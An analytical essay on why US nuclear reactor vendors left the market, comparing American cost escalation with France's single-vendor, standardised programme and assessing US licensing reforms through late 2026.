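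| Babcock & Wilcox | Large reactors from 1966; 11 under construction or on order in 1981 | 1976 | Stopped selling large reactors; put its reactor services into a venture with France's Framatome around 1989 |
| General Atomic | Gas-cooled reactors; one large plant built, in Colorado, and the other large orders cancelled | Early 1970s | Backed out of its remaining contracts by 1975 |
| Allis-Chalmers | Small demonstration plants | Early 1960s | Left in the mid-1960s |

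The 1981 figures come from *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology. The four vendors still in the market in 1981 all sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. Westinghouse and GE had 70 percent of the reactors under construction or on order.

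The vendors left gradually. Factories had enough work to last until 1984, but announced closures and consolidations had already removed about two-thirds of US capacity to supply nuclear plants. The vendors still earned money from refuelling and modifying existing plants. A company could therefore take its last order, close its factory and leave the business at dates more than a decade apart, so the count of vendors in any year depends on which date one uses.

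The reactor vendors' suppliers were leaving too. Makers of nuclear components commonly held an "N-stamp", a quality certificate from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The NRC did not specifically require the stamp, but some states did. Keeping it cost a company between $25,000 and $150,000 a year, mostly for staff and paperwork. One manufacturer told OTA that a valve it normally sold for about $300 cost $4,000 with the stamp, and that it should probably charge more at such low volumes. The number of American firms with stamps fell by 15 to 20 percent between 1979 and the early 1980s. Fixed costs are harder to cover as the market shrinks. A new reactor vendor would also have needed these suppliers.

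### How much of the cost came from regulation

*The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, another chapter of the OTA report, uses the analyst Charles Komanoff's cost figures, which exclude interest. In 1982 dollars, a typical plant completed in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt, and one completed in 1978 cost $1,020. The median estimate for plants due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725.

General inflation explains only part of the earlier rise. The cost per kilowatt of newly completed plants, unadjusted for inflation, rose by 136 percent between 1972 and 1976. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that it would have risen by about 60 percent if it had followed construction prices and interest rates. They attribute most of the cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks in factories, construction and the AEC's offices, and the later increases mainly to changes in licensing, many of which opponents of the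 plants had brought about. They based this view on a narrative history because they thought the plants were too few and too different for a reliable statistical test.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, broke the increase into parts. They first found that, across 107 American plants, overnight cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. To check whether design changes were hiding savings from repetition, they separately examined the four standard designs that utilities had built most. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

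They then compared the costs of one Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987 across 61 categories. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. New safety rules created much work for engineers and supervisors, but so did rework and poor planning. The accounts don't separate these causes, so the 72 percent can't be taken as regulation's share.

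Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase in its direct cost to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Changes from research and development, chiefly to the design, accounted for about another 30 percent, and most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons. However, the building represents only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's cost, and 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, long after orders had stopped. Some of the design changes were also meant to improve safety. The study therefore shows that regulation was one of several causes, but it does not show how much regulation added to the cost of the plants that utilities cancelled in the 1970s.

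Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) asked whether the escalation was peculiar to the United States. Their data covered the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the research group that employed two of the three. Costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the other countries, and they fell continuously in South Korea. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives the paper's American figures as roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for later plants. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

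Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, which depends on how long a plant takes to build. They also argued that the falling costs of small reactors in the 1950s and early 1960s are a poor guide to the costs of later reactors many times larger. By their reading, South Korea was the only country in the original paper where costs fell in the modern era, and its figures came from its nuclear utility without an independent audit. They disputed the French figures too. Their complaint that nobody could check the data is somewhat weaker now that the Breakthrough Institute offers the data for download.

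Koomey and colleagues have the better case on interest, at least for explaining why utilities stopped buying reactors. Utilities have to pay the interest, and Eash-Gates and colleagues report that it made up about 65 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with 35 percent for those begun a decade earlier. The international comparison is still useful because governments regulated reactors in all seven countries. If costs rose much less in some of them, a licensing requirement alone cannot explain the American increase. How the United States licensed plants, or how its utilities built them, must also have mattered. Both sides agree that American costs rose and that Three Mile Island added to them.

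### When utilities stopped ordering

The Energy Information Administration counted a cancellation only if a utility had ordered the reactor's steam supply system from a vendor, so its figures measure sales the vendors lost.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
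| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Montgomery and Quirk's counts differ by a few reactors in some years but show the same collapse in 1975. Utilities later cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors they ordered from that year on.

Orders kept rising until 1973, even though the new licensing requirements arrived in 1971 and 1972, which suggests that tighter licensing was not enough to stop them. But utilities may not have understood what the requirements would cost until they saw the bills. Average costs rose from about $300 per kilowatt for plants completed in 1974 to about $425 for those completed in 1975 and $560 in 1976. Licensing could therefore have discouraged buyers several years late, so it is hard to rule out as a cause of the low orders after 1975. It is less convincing as the cause of the initial fall, which had begun in 1974.

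Slower growth in electricity demand fits that fall better. Demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles it in ten years. An oil embargo pushed up energy prices in 1973, and from then to 1982 demand grew by 2.6 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 27 years. If slower growth was the cause, utilities would have stopped ordering soon after 1973 and kept cancelling for years as they lowered their forecasts, and they did. According to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of lower demand forecasts and worsening finances. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also lists slower growth first among the causes.

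Weak demand cannot be the only cause, however, because it should have hurt coal plants too. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled 100 reactors but only 39 plants burning coal or other fossil fuels. In the early 1980s they were still planning new coal plants but had stopped planning new nuclear ones. Coal plants needed no NRC licence and took less time to build. Their cost had also risen less, roughly threefold after inflation, compared with more than fivefold for nuclear plants. Licensing probably explains some of that difference.

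High interest rates would also have hurt nuclear plants most, since so much of their cost comes before they sell any power. If interest rates drove the cancellations, these should have risen with the cost of borrowing, and investor-owned utilities should have cancelled more readily than public ones, which could raise money more easily. The first prediction fits the early years poorly. Average yields on new A-rated utility bonds nearly doubled from 4.7 percent in 1965 to 9.2 percent in 1970, yet utilities placed a great wave of orders in 1972 and 1973. The prediction fits the heavy cancellations of 1980 to 1982 better, since yields had reached 13.4 percent by 1980. The second prediction has modest support. Investor-owned utilities supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity and accounted for 88 of the 100 cancelled reactors. But the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility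 that could borrow freely, dropped four reactors in 1982, when its lower demand forecasts had made several of its planned reactors hard to justify.

If poor project management raised costs, we would expect large differences between utilities that built under the same federal rules, though not a rise in any particular year. Costs did differ widely. For plants due in the 1980s, the OTA chapter puts Duke Power's McGuire station at $840 per kilowatt and Long Island Lighting's Shoreham at about $3,500, in 1982 dollars. Each site a utility had already built on reduced the cost of the next by 8 to 10 percent. Labour costs and local conditions also varied, so management does not explain all of the difference. Experienced builders faced rising costs too. Florida Power & Light finished its second St. Lucie reactor in 1983 after only six years of construction, but it cost about 50 percent more, after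 inflation, than the first, from 1976. The company had intended the two to be identical apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in managing the work.

Three Mile Island can explain only what happened after March 1979. By then new orders had been scarce for four years, and utilities had already cancelled at least 52 of the 100 reactors they would cancel by the end of 1982. Koomey and colleagues put the share cancelled before the accident at 40 percent, presumably because their total includes later cancellations. The accident probably did more damage to plants under construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour fell steeply between 1979 and 1980. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, costs soared for the plants under construction at the time, about a third of the American fleet. Until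 1980, utilities had cancelled only reactors they had not started building. In the next three years they abandoned 18 that were already under construction, though high interest rates and further cuts to demand forecasts would also have encouraged this.

Utilities' explanations suggest a mixture of causes. Utilities cited lower demand for 52 of the 100 cancellations, lack of finance for 44 and regulation for 38, often giving more than one reason. They named finance as the only cause in five cases, but never named regulation as the only cause. These answers may be biased, because state commissions let utilities recover the cost of an abandoned plant from customers only if they had spent the money prudently. Utilities therefore had a reason to blame the economy or the NRC rather than their own mistakes.

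On this evidence, licensing was only part of the reason the vendors left. With electricity demand growing just 2.6 percent a year, utilities would have cancelled many reactors even if the rules had stayed as they were in 1970. But licensing raised the cost and risk of the remaining plants, which made orders less likely to return once the surplus of generating capacity ran out.

The surviving vendors earned little rent on new plants because they had almost no buyers. According to Hibbs, GE and Westinghouse in 2017 made their money mainly from fuel and engineering services, which they supplied to about two-thirds of the world's 450 operating reactors. A newcomer would have had trouble competing for that work, since the two companies, their partners and the firms they had bought had developed the technology in those plants. Selling new reactors was still risky, and Westinghouse went bankrupt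 that same year after cost overruns on two American projects.

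## One vendor and one design: France compared with the United States

France also had very few reactor vendors, but this was what the state and its electricity company wanted. While American vendors were losing their customers, France ordered 58 reactors from a single company, and their cost rose far less than that of American plants. The single vendor may not be the reason, because France also built the same few designs repeatedly, and a country can buy many designs from one vendor or have several vendors build the same design.

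### How France came to have one vendor

In France, the limit on entry began when one company became essentially the only buyer of large power plants. According to the history *Political Designs*, a law of April 1946 merged the country's private electricity companies into Électricité de France (EDF), which answered to the finance ministry for its spending and to the industry ministry for its plans. EDF had been standardising its coal and oil plants since 1948, as *Plant standardization* notes, so this was already its practice when it turned to reactors.

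In 1970 EDF placed its first orders with Framatome, which held a Westinghouse licence for pressurised water reactors. A rival, Alsthom, held GE's licence for boiling water reactors. OTA's *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* (1981) explains that Alsthom lost because it had no forge big enough to make reactor vessels and would have had to buy them from Framatome or from abroad. France dropped the boiling water reactor to secure enough work for its own factories, not because the pressurised water reactor was technically better. Framatome then built the reactors and Alsthom the turbines. Multinational Monitor (1983) adds that EDF and the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, favoured a Framatome monopoly because standard equipment would cost less. The CEA also wanted to compete with American companies in Europe.

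The orders multiplied after the oil crisis of 1973, when France depended on imported oil for about two-thirds of its energy. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*, the government decided in 1974 to expand nuclear power rapidly.

France's choice of a single vendor was industrial policy. No licensing standard excluded Alsthom, but a rival that met every safety rule would still have had no buyer. The result resembled a numerical limit of one vendor, though it came from a purchasing decision. A single buyer can also hold down a monopolist's rent if it knows what the product should cost. EDF knew this because its thousands of engineers designed the plants and managed construction. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012) quotes EDF's former head Marcel Boiteux as saying that cost control extended "to the beefsteak" in the site canteens.

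### Six series of reactors

EDF ordered reactors in series. The building times in the table are Grubler's averages, measured from the start of construction to first grid connection.

| Series | Capacity of each reactor (MW) | Reactors built | Construction period | Average building time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–79 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–85 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–87 | 67 |
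| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1977–86 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–93 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,450 | 4 | 1984–99 | 126 |

France's three 900-megawatt reactor series differed mainly in their intermediate cooling systems. The P'4 was a more French version of the Westinghouse-licensed P4, and the N4 was a new French design with different steam generators, pumps and control room. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a large sample of American reactors.

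American plants varied much more. The vendor supplied the reactor and its cooling circuit. An *architect-engineer* designed most of the rest, including the piping, wiring and containment building, and usually supervised construction. Each utility added its own specifications. *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* counts 59 utilities, 12 architect-engineering firms and four vendors. Its list of plants under construction or on order in 1981 shows 28 different pairings of vendor and architect-engineer. Even if Westinghouse had driven out its three competitors, its reactors would still have had to fit into plants designed by a dozen firms for dozens of utilities.

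### Standardisation without a monopoly

*Standardisation* means building successive plants to the same detailed design, so that drawings, parts, training and safety reviews carry over from one to the next. It doesn't depend on the number of vendors. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013), which classifies reactors by cooling system and containment, lists six models from Framatome, which had a monopoly in France, and six from Westinghouse in the United States, where it had three competitors. However, Framatome built more reactors of each model, and EDF kept the rest of the plant more uniform.

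Several vendors can also build a single design. *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* considered a single national plant design, for which existing vendors and engineering firms would have supplied parts and services.

American licensing also did not prevent utilities from sharing a design. A group of five utilities called SNUPPS hired Westinghouse and the engineering firm Bechtel to build identical plants at different sites. NRC staff asked an average of 150 questions about each unit, compared with 700 for a custom-built plant. The members expected to save about 10 percent, but *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* found no hard data to support that estimate. By 1981 they had dropped two of their six planned units, and the rest were late and over budget, largely because of inflation, financing and regulatory concerns, which a shared design could not solve.

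### What repetition saved

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used 128 observations of overnight cost from the two countries to try to measure the savings from repetition. France published its costs for pairs of reactors, so they treated each pair as one observation. In 2010 euros, American costs ranged from about €600 per kilowatt for a plant finished in 1972 to €8,500 for Shoreham in 1989. French costs ranged from about €900 in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000.

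Cost and building time affect each other. A slow project costs more, but a utility may also pay extra to finish early. The researchers therefore estimated one equation for cost and another for building time, and used expected growth in electricity demand to isolate the effect of building time on cost. This works only if expected demand changes how soon a utility wants its plant and does not affect cost in any other way. That is doubtful in a boom, when utilities all order at once and suppliers cannot keep up, although the researchers adjusted for the number of reactors under construction.

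Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that experience clearly reduced costs only when the same architect-engineer had already built the same model. Another firm's experience with that model made no clear difference, and experience with other models tended to lengthen construction. They put the saving on the second unit of a model at 12.4 percent, which looks too high. They estimated that costs fall by 0.124 percent for each 1 percent increase in experience, which compounds to about 8 percent when experience doubles.

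Variety in reactor models also slowed construction. One study measured variety by squaring each model's share of the reactors under construction and adding up the squares. A country building only one model scores 1, and a country building four in equal numbers scores 0.25. France averaged 0.47 and the United States 0.15. The study estimates that moving from the American figure to the French one would shorten construction by about a sixth. It suggests that suppliers struggle with varied orders and that regulators need longer to review many designs.

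Utilities that acted as their own architect-engineers paid roughly 23 percent less to build reactors, other things equal. EDF always did this, and so did some American utilities. Part of France's cost advantage may therefore have come from EDF managing its own construction rather than from having a single vendor.

### How much French costs rose

French costs rose despite the repetition, but researchers disagree about how much. When Grubler first studied the increase, EDF's costs for individual plants were not public, so he inferred them from the company's annual construction spending and the usual timing of such spending. He found that the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, rose by a factor of 2.5 before the N4 series, and by a factor of nearly 3 when that series is included.

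The Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office, published the actual figures in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) to show that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors and too high for the later ones. The table scales both sets of figures so that the CP0 series averages 100.

| Series | Grubler's estimates | Official accounts |
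|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 100 | 100 |
| CP1 | 112 | 122 |
| CP2 | 133 | 129 |
| P4 | 141 | 146 |
| P'4 | 171 | 140 |
| N4 | 224–271 | 165 |

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put the rise at a factor of about 1.5, comparing the first pair of reactors, at Fessenheim, with the last, at Civaux. But Chooz, finished two years before Civaux, cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as Fessenheim. Their figure is therefore on the low side, though even a doubling is far less than the sevenfold American increase they cite.

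The official figures also show that repetition lowered costs in some series. The first pair of reactors was the most expensive in the P4, P'4 and N4 series, and in the N4 series Civaux cost 23 percent less than Chooz. The three 900-megawatt series show no such pattern.

The reasons for the overall rise in costs are also disputed. *The costs of the nuclear power sector* (Cour des Comptes, 2012) attributes it largely to stricter safety requirements. Grubler thinks safety mattered little and that costs rose because EDF wanted bigger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the CEA wanted technological leadership. If Grubler is right, having a single vendor did not stop the people in charge of the standard designs from changing them. The N4 fits this account, but the P'4 does not. Grubler describes its redesign as a cause of higher costs, but in the official figures it was slightly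 cheaper than the P4.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns and outages tended to cost more, which gives the auditors some support. But they had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, date and design all changed together. They also found that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, whereas Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who included American plants, found the opposite. Neither result is firm enough to settle the argument.

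### One defect in many reactors

When reactors share one design, a fault in one could require expensive changes to the whole series. *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* listed this among the difficulties that the French themselves recognised in 1981. It compared the risk to that of an airline industry flying only the DC-10, an airliner that could be grounded by a fault in its engine mountings. American utilities bought different kinds of plant to avoid this risk.

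The French had their own case 40 years later. In October 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection at Civaux, EDF found cracks in pipes belonging to the emergency core cooling system. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF shut all four N4 reactors by the end of the year and then found similar cracks at Penly, a P'4 plant. By the spring of 2022 it had taken 12 reactors offline to inspect or repair them. At the peak in late summer, 32 of its 56 reactors were offline, many of them for ordinary maintenance, some of which the pandemic had delayed.

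Nuclear output fell 23 percent, from 361 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2021 to 279 in 2022. The cracks probably caused most of this drop. EDF had expected to generate 330 to 360 TWh in 2022, but by May it had lowered the forecast to between 280 and 300, citing the corrosion. That year France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in 42 years, while Russia's cuts to gas supplies were making electricity very expensive across Europe. Output had recovered to 380 TWh by 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association.

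EDF traced the problem mainly to the layout of the pipes in the N4 and P'4 series, which together have 16 reactors. The older 900-megawatt reactors, with a different layout, were much less affected. If France had built all its reactors to the N4 design, it might have had to inspect them all at once. Uniformity also helped, because after the discovery at Civaux engineers knew which pipes to check elsewhere and could reuse the same repair.

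### What else differed between the two countries

Besides a single vendor, France had a state-owned utility (EDF), cheap finance and unusual political support. EDF paid for about half of the programme from its own revenue and borrowed most of the rest with government guarantees. All four major parties backed nuclear power, and opponents could do little to delay a plant. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that the Three Mile Island accident lengthened construction in the United States but had no significant effect in France. France would probably have built faster than the United States even with two or three vendors.

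Other countries' records also make it hard to attribute France's results to its single vendor. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data on six countries, Japan built its reactors in about four years on average, although it had several vendors and more variety than France. Britain had the most uniform construction programme of the six, but its reactors took more than eight and a half years.

France's experience shows that a country can rely on one vendor and still build dozens of reactors quickly at moderate cost. France never tried a second vendor, so its experience is not evidence that adding one would have made the reactors more expensive. The savings that researchers can identify came from repeating a design under the same engineer, and a market with several vendors could achieve the same savings if each vendor had enough orders.

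At Flamanville 3, France kept the same vendor and buyer but changed the design, and the reactor was finished years late and far over budget. EDF began building it to a new design, the EPR, in 2007, more than a decade after starting its previous reactor. ITIF's *Lessons From France’s Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that the budget was €3.3 billion and the schedule 54 months. The reactor took 17 years to connect to the grid and cost €13.2 billion by EDF's count, or €23.7 billion by the Cour des Comptes'. EDF now plans to build six reactors to a simplified version of the design, the EPR2.

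## Lowering the barrier: US reactor licensing reform, 1989 to 2026

If licensing kept companies out of the American reactor business, more should enter when licensing becomes easier. The United States has eased its rules several times since 1989, which provides an imperfect test of this claim. Earlier vendors left partly because electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, while the latest reforms coincide with fast-growing demand and federal subsidies. A company that enters now may be responding to the reforms, the demand or the subsidies.

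### Part 52 and the licences nobody used

In 1989 the NRC issued Part 52, which introduced combined licences and certified designs. A utility no longer had to spend most of the money before getting its operating licence, as it did under Part 50. A utility can also have its site approved in advance. Once the NRC has certified a design or approved a site, it treats the questions settled at that stage as largely closed. During construction, inspectors check the plant against criteria written into the licence.

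From 2007, utilities applied to build 28 reactors this way, and by 2018 the NRC had licensed 14. Utilities completed two of these, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, and abandoned another two during construction in South Carolina. They never started the other ten, evidently for reasons other than licensing. Natural gas was cheap and electricity demand had barely grown since the 2008 recession. Licensing under Part 52 was still slow, taking about four years for Vogtle, so a quicker process might have attracted more applicants.

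Part 52 helped new vendors less than it helped utilities. Nearly all the certificates went to established companies, and the first for a start-up's design, NuScale's small reactor, came only in 2023. Later that year, the public utilities planning the first NuScale plant cancelled it because its expected cost had risen. A certificate continues to benefit the company that holds it. A utility that picks Westinghouse's AP1000, the model built at Vogtle, can skip much of the review that a new design would need. In October 2026 the NRC renewed the AP1000's certificate until 2066 and added lessons from Vogtle to reduce repeated reviews, according to Newsroom America, which republishes the agency's press releases.

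### Two acts, an order and Part 53

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to write rules by the end of 2027 that would suit any reactor technology. It also led the agency to adopt standard schedules for its reviews, but these were not binding.

Congress had mainly held the NRC accountable for accidents, but the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, made it accountable for delay as well. The act requires the NRC to license and regulate efficiently, in a manner that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also lowered the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants with advanced reactor designs.

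President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it, he made "lowering regulatory and cost barriers to entry" national policy and blamed the NRC for the lack of new plants. According to the order, utilities completed 133 reactors that the government had authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

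The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The new rules had to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on building and operating a new reactor, and one year for decisions on keeping an old one running. Caps on fees would enforce the deadlines. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so slow reviews have brought it more revenue, but it couldn't charge for work after a review reached the cap. The NRC can still refuse an application, but the order says the process must let "a reasonably diligent applicant" succeed in the time allowed. Another provision would restrict the NRC's power to demand design changes during construction, which had been very expensive in the 1970s.

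Part 53, the rules that Congress asked for in 2019, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC (2026) explained that Part 50 was written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other kinds had to apply for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs. Part 53 sets safety standards for any reactor technology and lets applicants use a risk analysis to show how their designs meet them. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* points out that applicants may still choose Part 50 or 52, and that the NRC expects those who choose Part 53 to support their safety case with more rigorous analysis. A small company may find producing that analysis as hard as obtaining exemptions.

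NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and applications to cost half as much or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). A draft analysis from 2023 put the net saving to industry and the agency at between $53.6 million and $68.2 million for a single applicant. That would matter a great deal to a start-up with no revenue, but it would be only about 2 percent of the cost of a hypothetical $3 billion plant. The estimate does not include everything that licensing can add to the cost of a plant, but it suggests that faster licensing alone won't make an uneconomic reactor worth building.

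Several developers told the NRC they were interested in Part 53. By mid-November 2026 none had applied under it, according to the investment newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). Seven months is a short time to prepare a reactor application, so the lack of applications is weak evidence about the rule's eventual effect.

### The wider overhaul

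The NRC has also proposed revising its existing rules, in a 553-page document (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC independently of its staff, described the main changes in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Requirements for studying a site would depend on the radiation dose that could reach its boundary if the plant's safety systems failed. Designers would generally not have to analyse events they expect less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Across 100 reactors, an event at that threshold would happen about once in 10,000 years if the estimate was right.

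One proposal would simplify quality assurance, the checks on parts and workmanship that had made nuclear components so expensive. It would apply only to repeat plants whose safety equipment matched that of the first plant built to the design, so a newcomer building its first reactor would still have to follow the old rules. The ACRS suggested that the NRC reconsider this restriction.

In October 2026 the NRC made it easier to use results from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department (formerly the Defense Department) had authorised. The executive order had said the NRC should not revisit risks those departments had already addressed. Under the NRC's more cautious final rule, an applicant may cite the earlier authorisation as evidence, but must show how it satisfies the NRC's own requirements and account for any differences in the design, the site or the hazards.

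This could help the companies in an Energy Department pilot programme, which lets developers build test reactors under the department's authority without an NRC licence. In August 2025 the department selected eleven projects from ten companies, none of which had sold a commercial power reactor. The country had fewer than ten reactor vendors when utilities were building most of its plants. The programme shows that many companies will enter when the first step is cheaper, but each still needs an NRC licence to turn its test reactor into a commercial plant.

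The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its change to the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on 17 November 2026. The committee will still review construction permits and operating licences, as the Atomic Energy Act requires, but the NRC intends to drop other work that its own rules had added. According to Gayed, the committee would no longer have to review licence renewals, and it would need the Commission's approval to start general studies. Its reports on new plants would focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" safety questions. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

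Dropping the renewal reviews helps existing plants, since only they have licences to renew. The gain is small, at 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 of travel for each of 85 expected renewals.

### Three permits in 2026

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026.

| Plant | Permit holder | Reactor | Progress towards building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | A subsidiary of TerraPower | One sodium-cooled reactor, designed by TerraPower with GE Hitachi | Non-nuclear site work began in 2024 |
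| Clinch River, Tennessee | Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | One 300 MW BWRX-300, from GE Vernova Hitachi | No construction date |
| Long Mott, Texas | A subsidiary of the chemical company Dow | Four 80 MW gas-cooled reactors, from X-energy | Preliminary investment decision expected in 2027 |

The reviews were quick by the standards of the early 1970s, when a construction permit could take more than three years. Clinch River took 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), and the NRC kept to an 18-month schedule for Long Mott. But TVA had a head start, because the NRC had approved the Clinch River site for small reactors in 2019 and had already reviewed an earlier GE Hitachi design that the BWRX-300 borrows from. The Long Mott review is more impressive, because its permit was the first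 for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years.

Some new vendors have entered the market. X-energy and TerraPower were both founded since 2000, though the BWRX-300 comes from GE's successor. New kinds of owner have also appeared. Dow wants steam as well as electricity for its chemical works, and a developer called Blue Energy filed part of an application for a BWRX-300 in Texas in September 2026.

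But the reforms of 2025 and 2026 can't have attracted the three permit holders, which had decided to enter under the old rules. Kemmerer's owner applied in March 2024, before the ADVANCE Act, and Dow applied in March 2025, two months before the executive order. TVA applied in May 2025, after years of preparation. All three applied for a construction permit, the first of the two steps in Part 50. The reforms may have shortened their wait, and the hope of reform may have encouraged them.

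All three projects also had federal help. The government owns TVA, and the other two projects are part of an Energy Department programme that shares the cost of first plants. It is therefore hard to say whether easier licensing alone would have been enough for any of them to go ahead.

A permit also does not commit its holder to build. TVA is still negotiating who will pay, and its interim chief executive said the priority was to keep people in its region from paying for a first-of-a-kind technology, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow's board has yet to approve construction. If it does, work could begin late in the decade. All three plants will still need operating licences. The executive order's 18-month limit covers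 permission both to build and to operate, so the NRC has not yet shown that it can complete the whole process in that time.

Investors don't seem to regard licensing as the main difficulty. By Gayed's figures, shares in NuScale and another reactor start-up, Oklo, fell by about 70 percent between January and the start of December 2026, while the NRC was easing its rules. This is weak evidence, since both stocks had risen very steeply in 2025, but a reform that removed a company's main obstacle would normally support its share price.

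### Speed and independence

Critics of the reforms, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argue that the White House is weakening a regulator whose value depends on its independence. The order told the NRC to cut staff and to reorganise in consultation with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit. Within days the agency said it would comply with White House directives, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025). In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. The remaining commissioners have reason to wonder whether they too would be dismissed if they refused a permit the president wanted.

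The NRC announced the broad overhaul on 11 September 2026, leaving itself about ten weeks to take comments, answer them and finish the text by the order's deadline. The ACRS supported the overhaul in general but warned that rules written so quickly, and covering so much, could contradict one another or create new weaknesses. For example, the draft guidance on siting didn't make clear whether applicants had to consider a sudden surge in the chain reaction, which in some very small reactors could do far more damage than a loss of cooling. The committee also doubted that meeting Part 50, which grew out of experience with water-cooled reactors, would guarantee enough layers of protection in designs with hardly any operating record.

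Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, replies that the old rules were written when engineers knew less and had poorer tools for analysing accidents, so removing some of them need not reduce safety. He cites the Clinch River and Long Mott permits as proof that the agency can be rigorous and quick. The NRC says the ACRS will spend its time where its expertise is most useful. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

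Nieh is probably right that a short review can be sound, particularly for a site and a design the staff already know. The critics have a stronger case against the overhaul, because the NRC's own expert committee found specific gaps in it. Nobody can tell from the permits whether the reviews have become less careful. Any mistake would show up only after the reactors started running, in the 2030s at the earliest.

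### What demand does to a safety barrier

Strict licensing did utilities little harm while they weren't ordering reactors, so they had no strong reason to fight it. When demand for electricity rises, every month of review delays a plant whose backers are easy to identify and often rich. *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) links the Clinch River approval to a race between utilities and technology companies to find new sources of power. The executive order lists artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear energy could supply. It also directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of more nuclear power when it makes licensing decisions.

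Demand for electricity doesn't explain every reform. Part 52 and the 2019 act both came when utilities needed little new capacity, and they were modest measures with long timetables. The binding deadlines, the fee caps and the smaller role for the safety committee came only after demand had picked up. Evidence that the old rules were stricter than safety required had existed for decades, and it is unlikely to have become so much more persuasive in two years.

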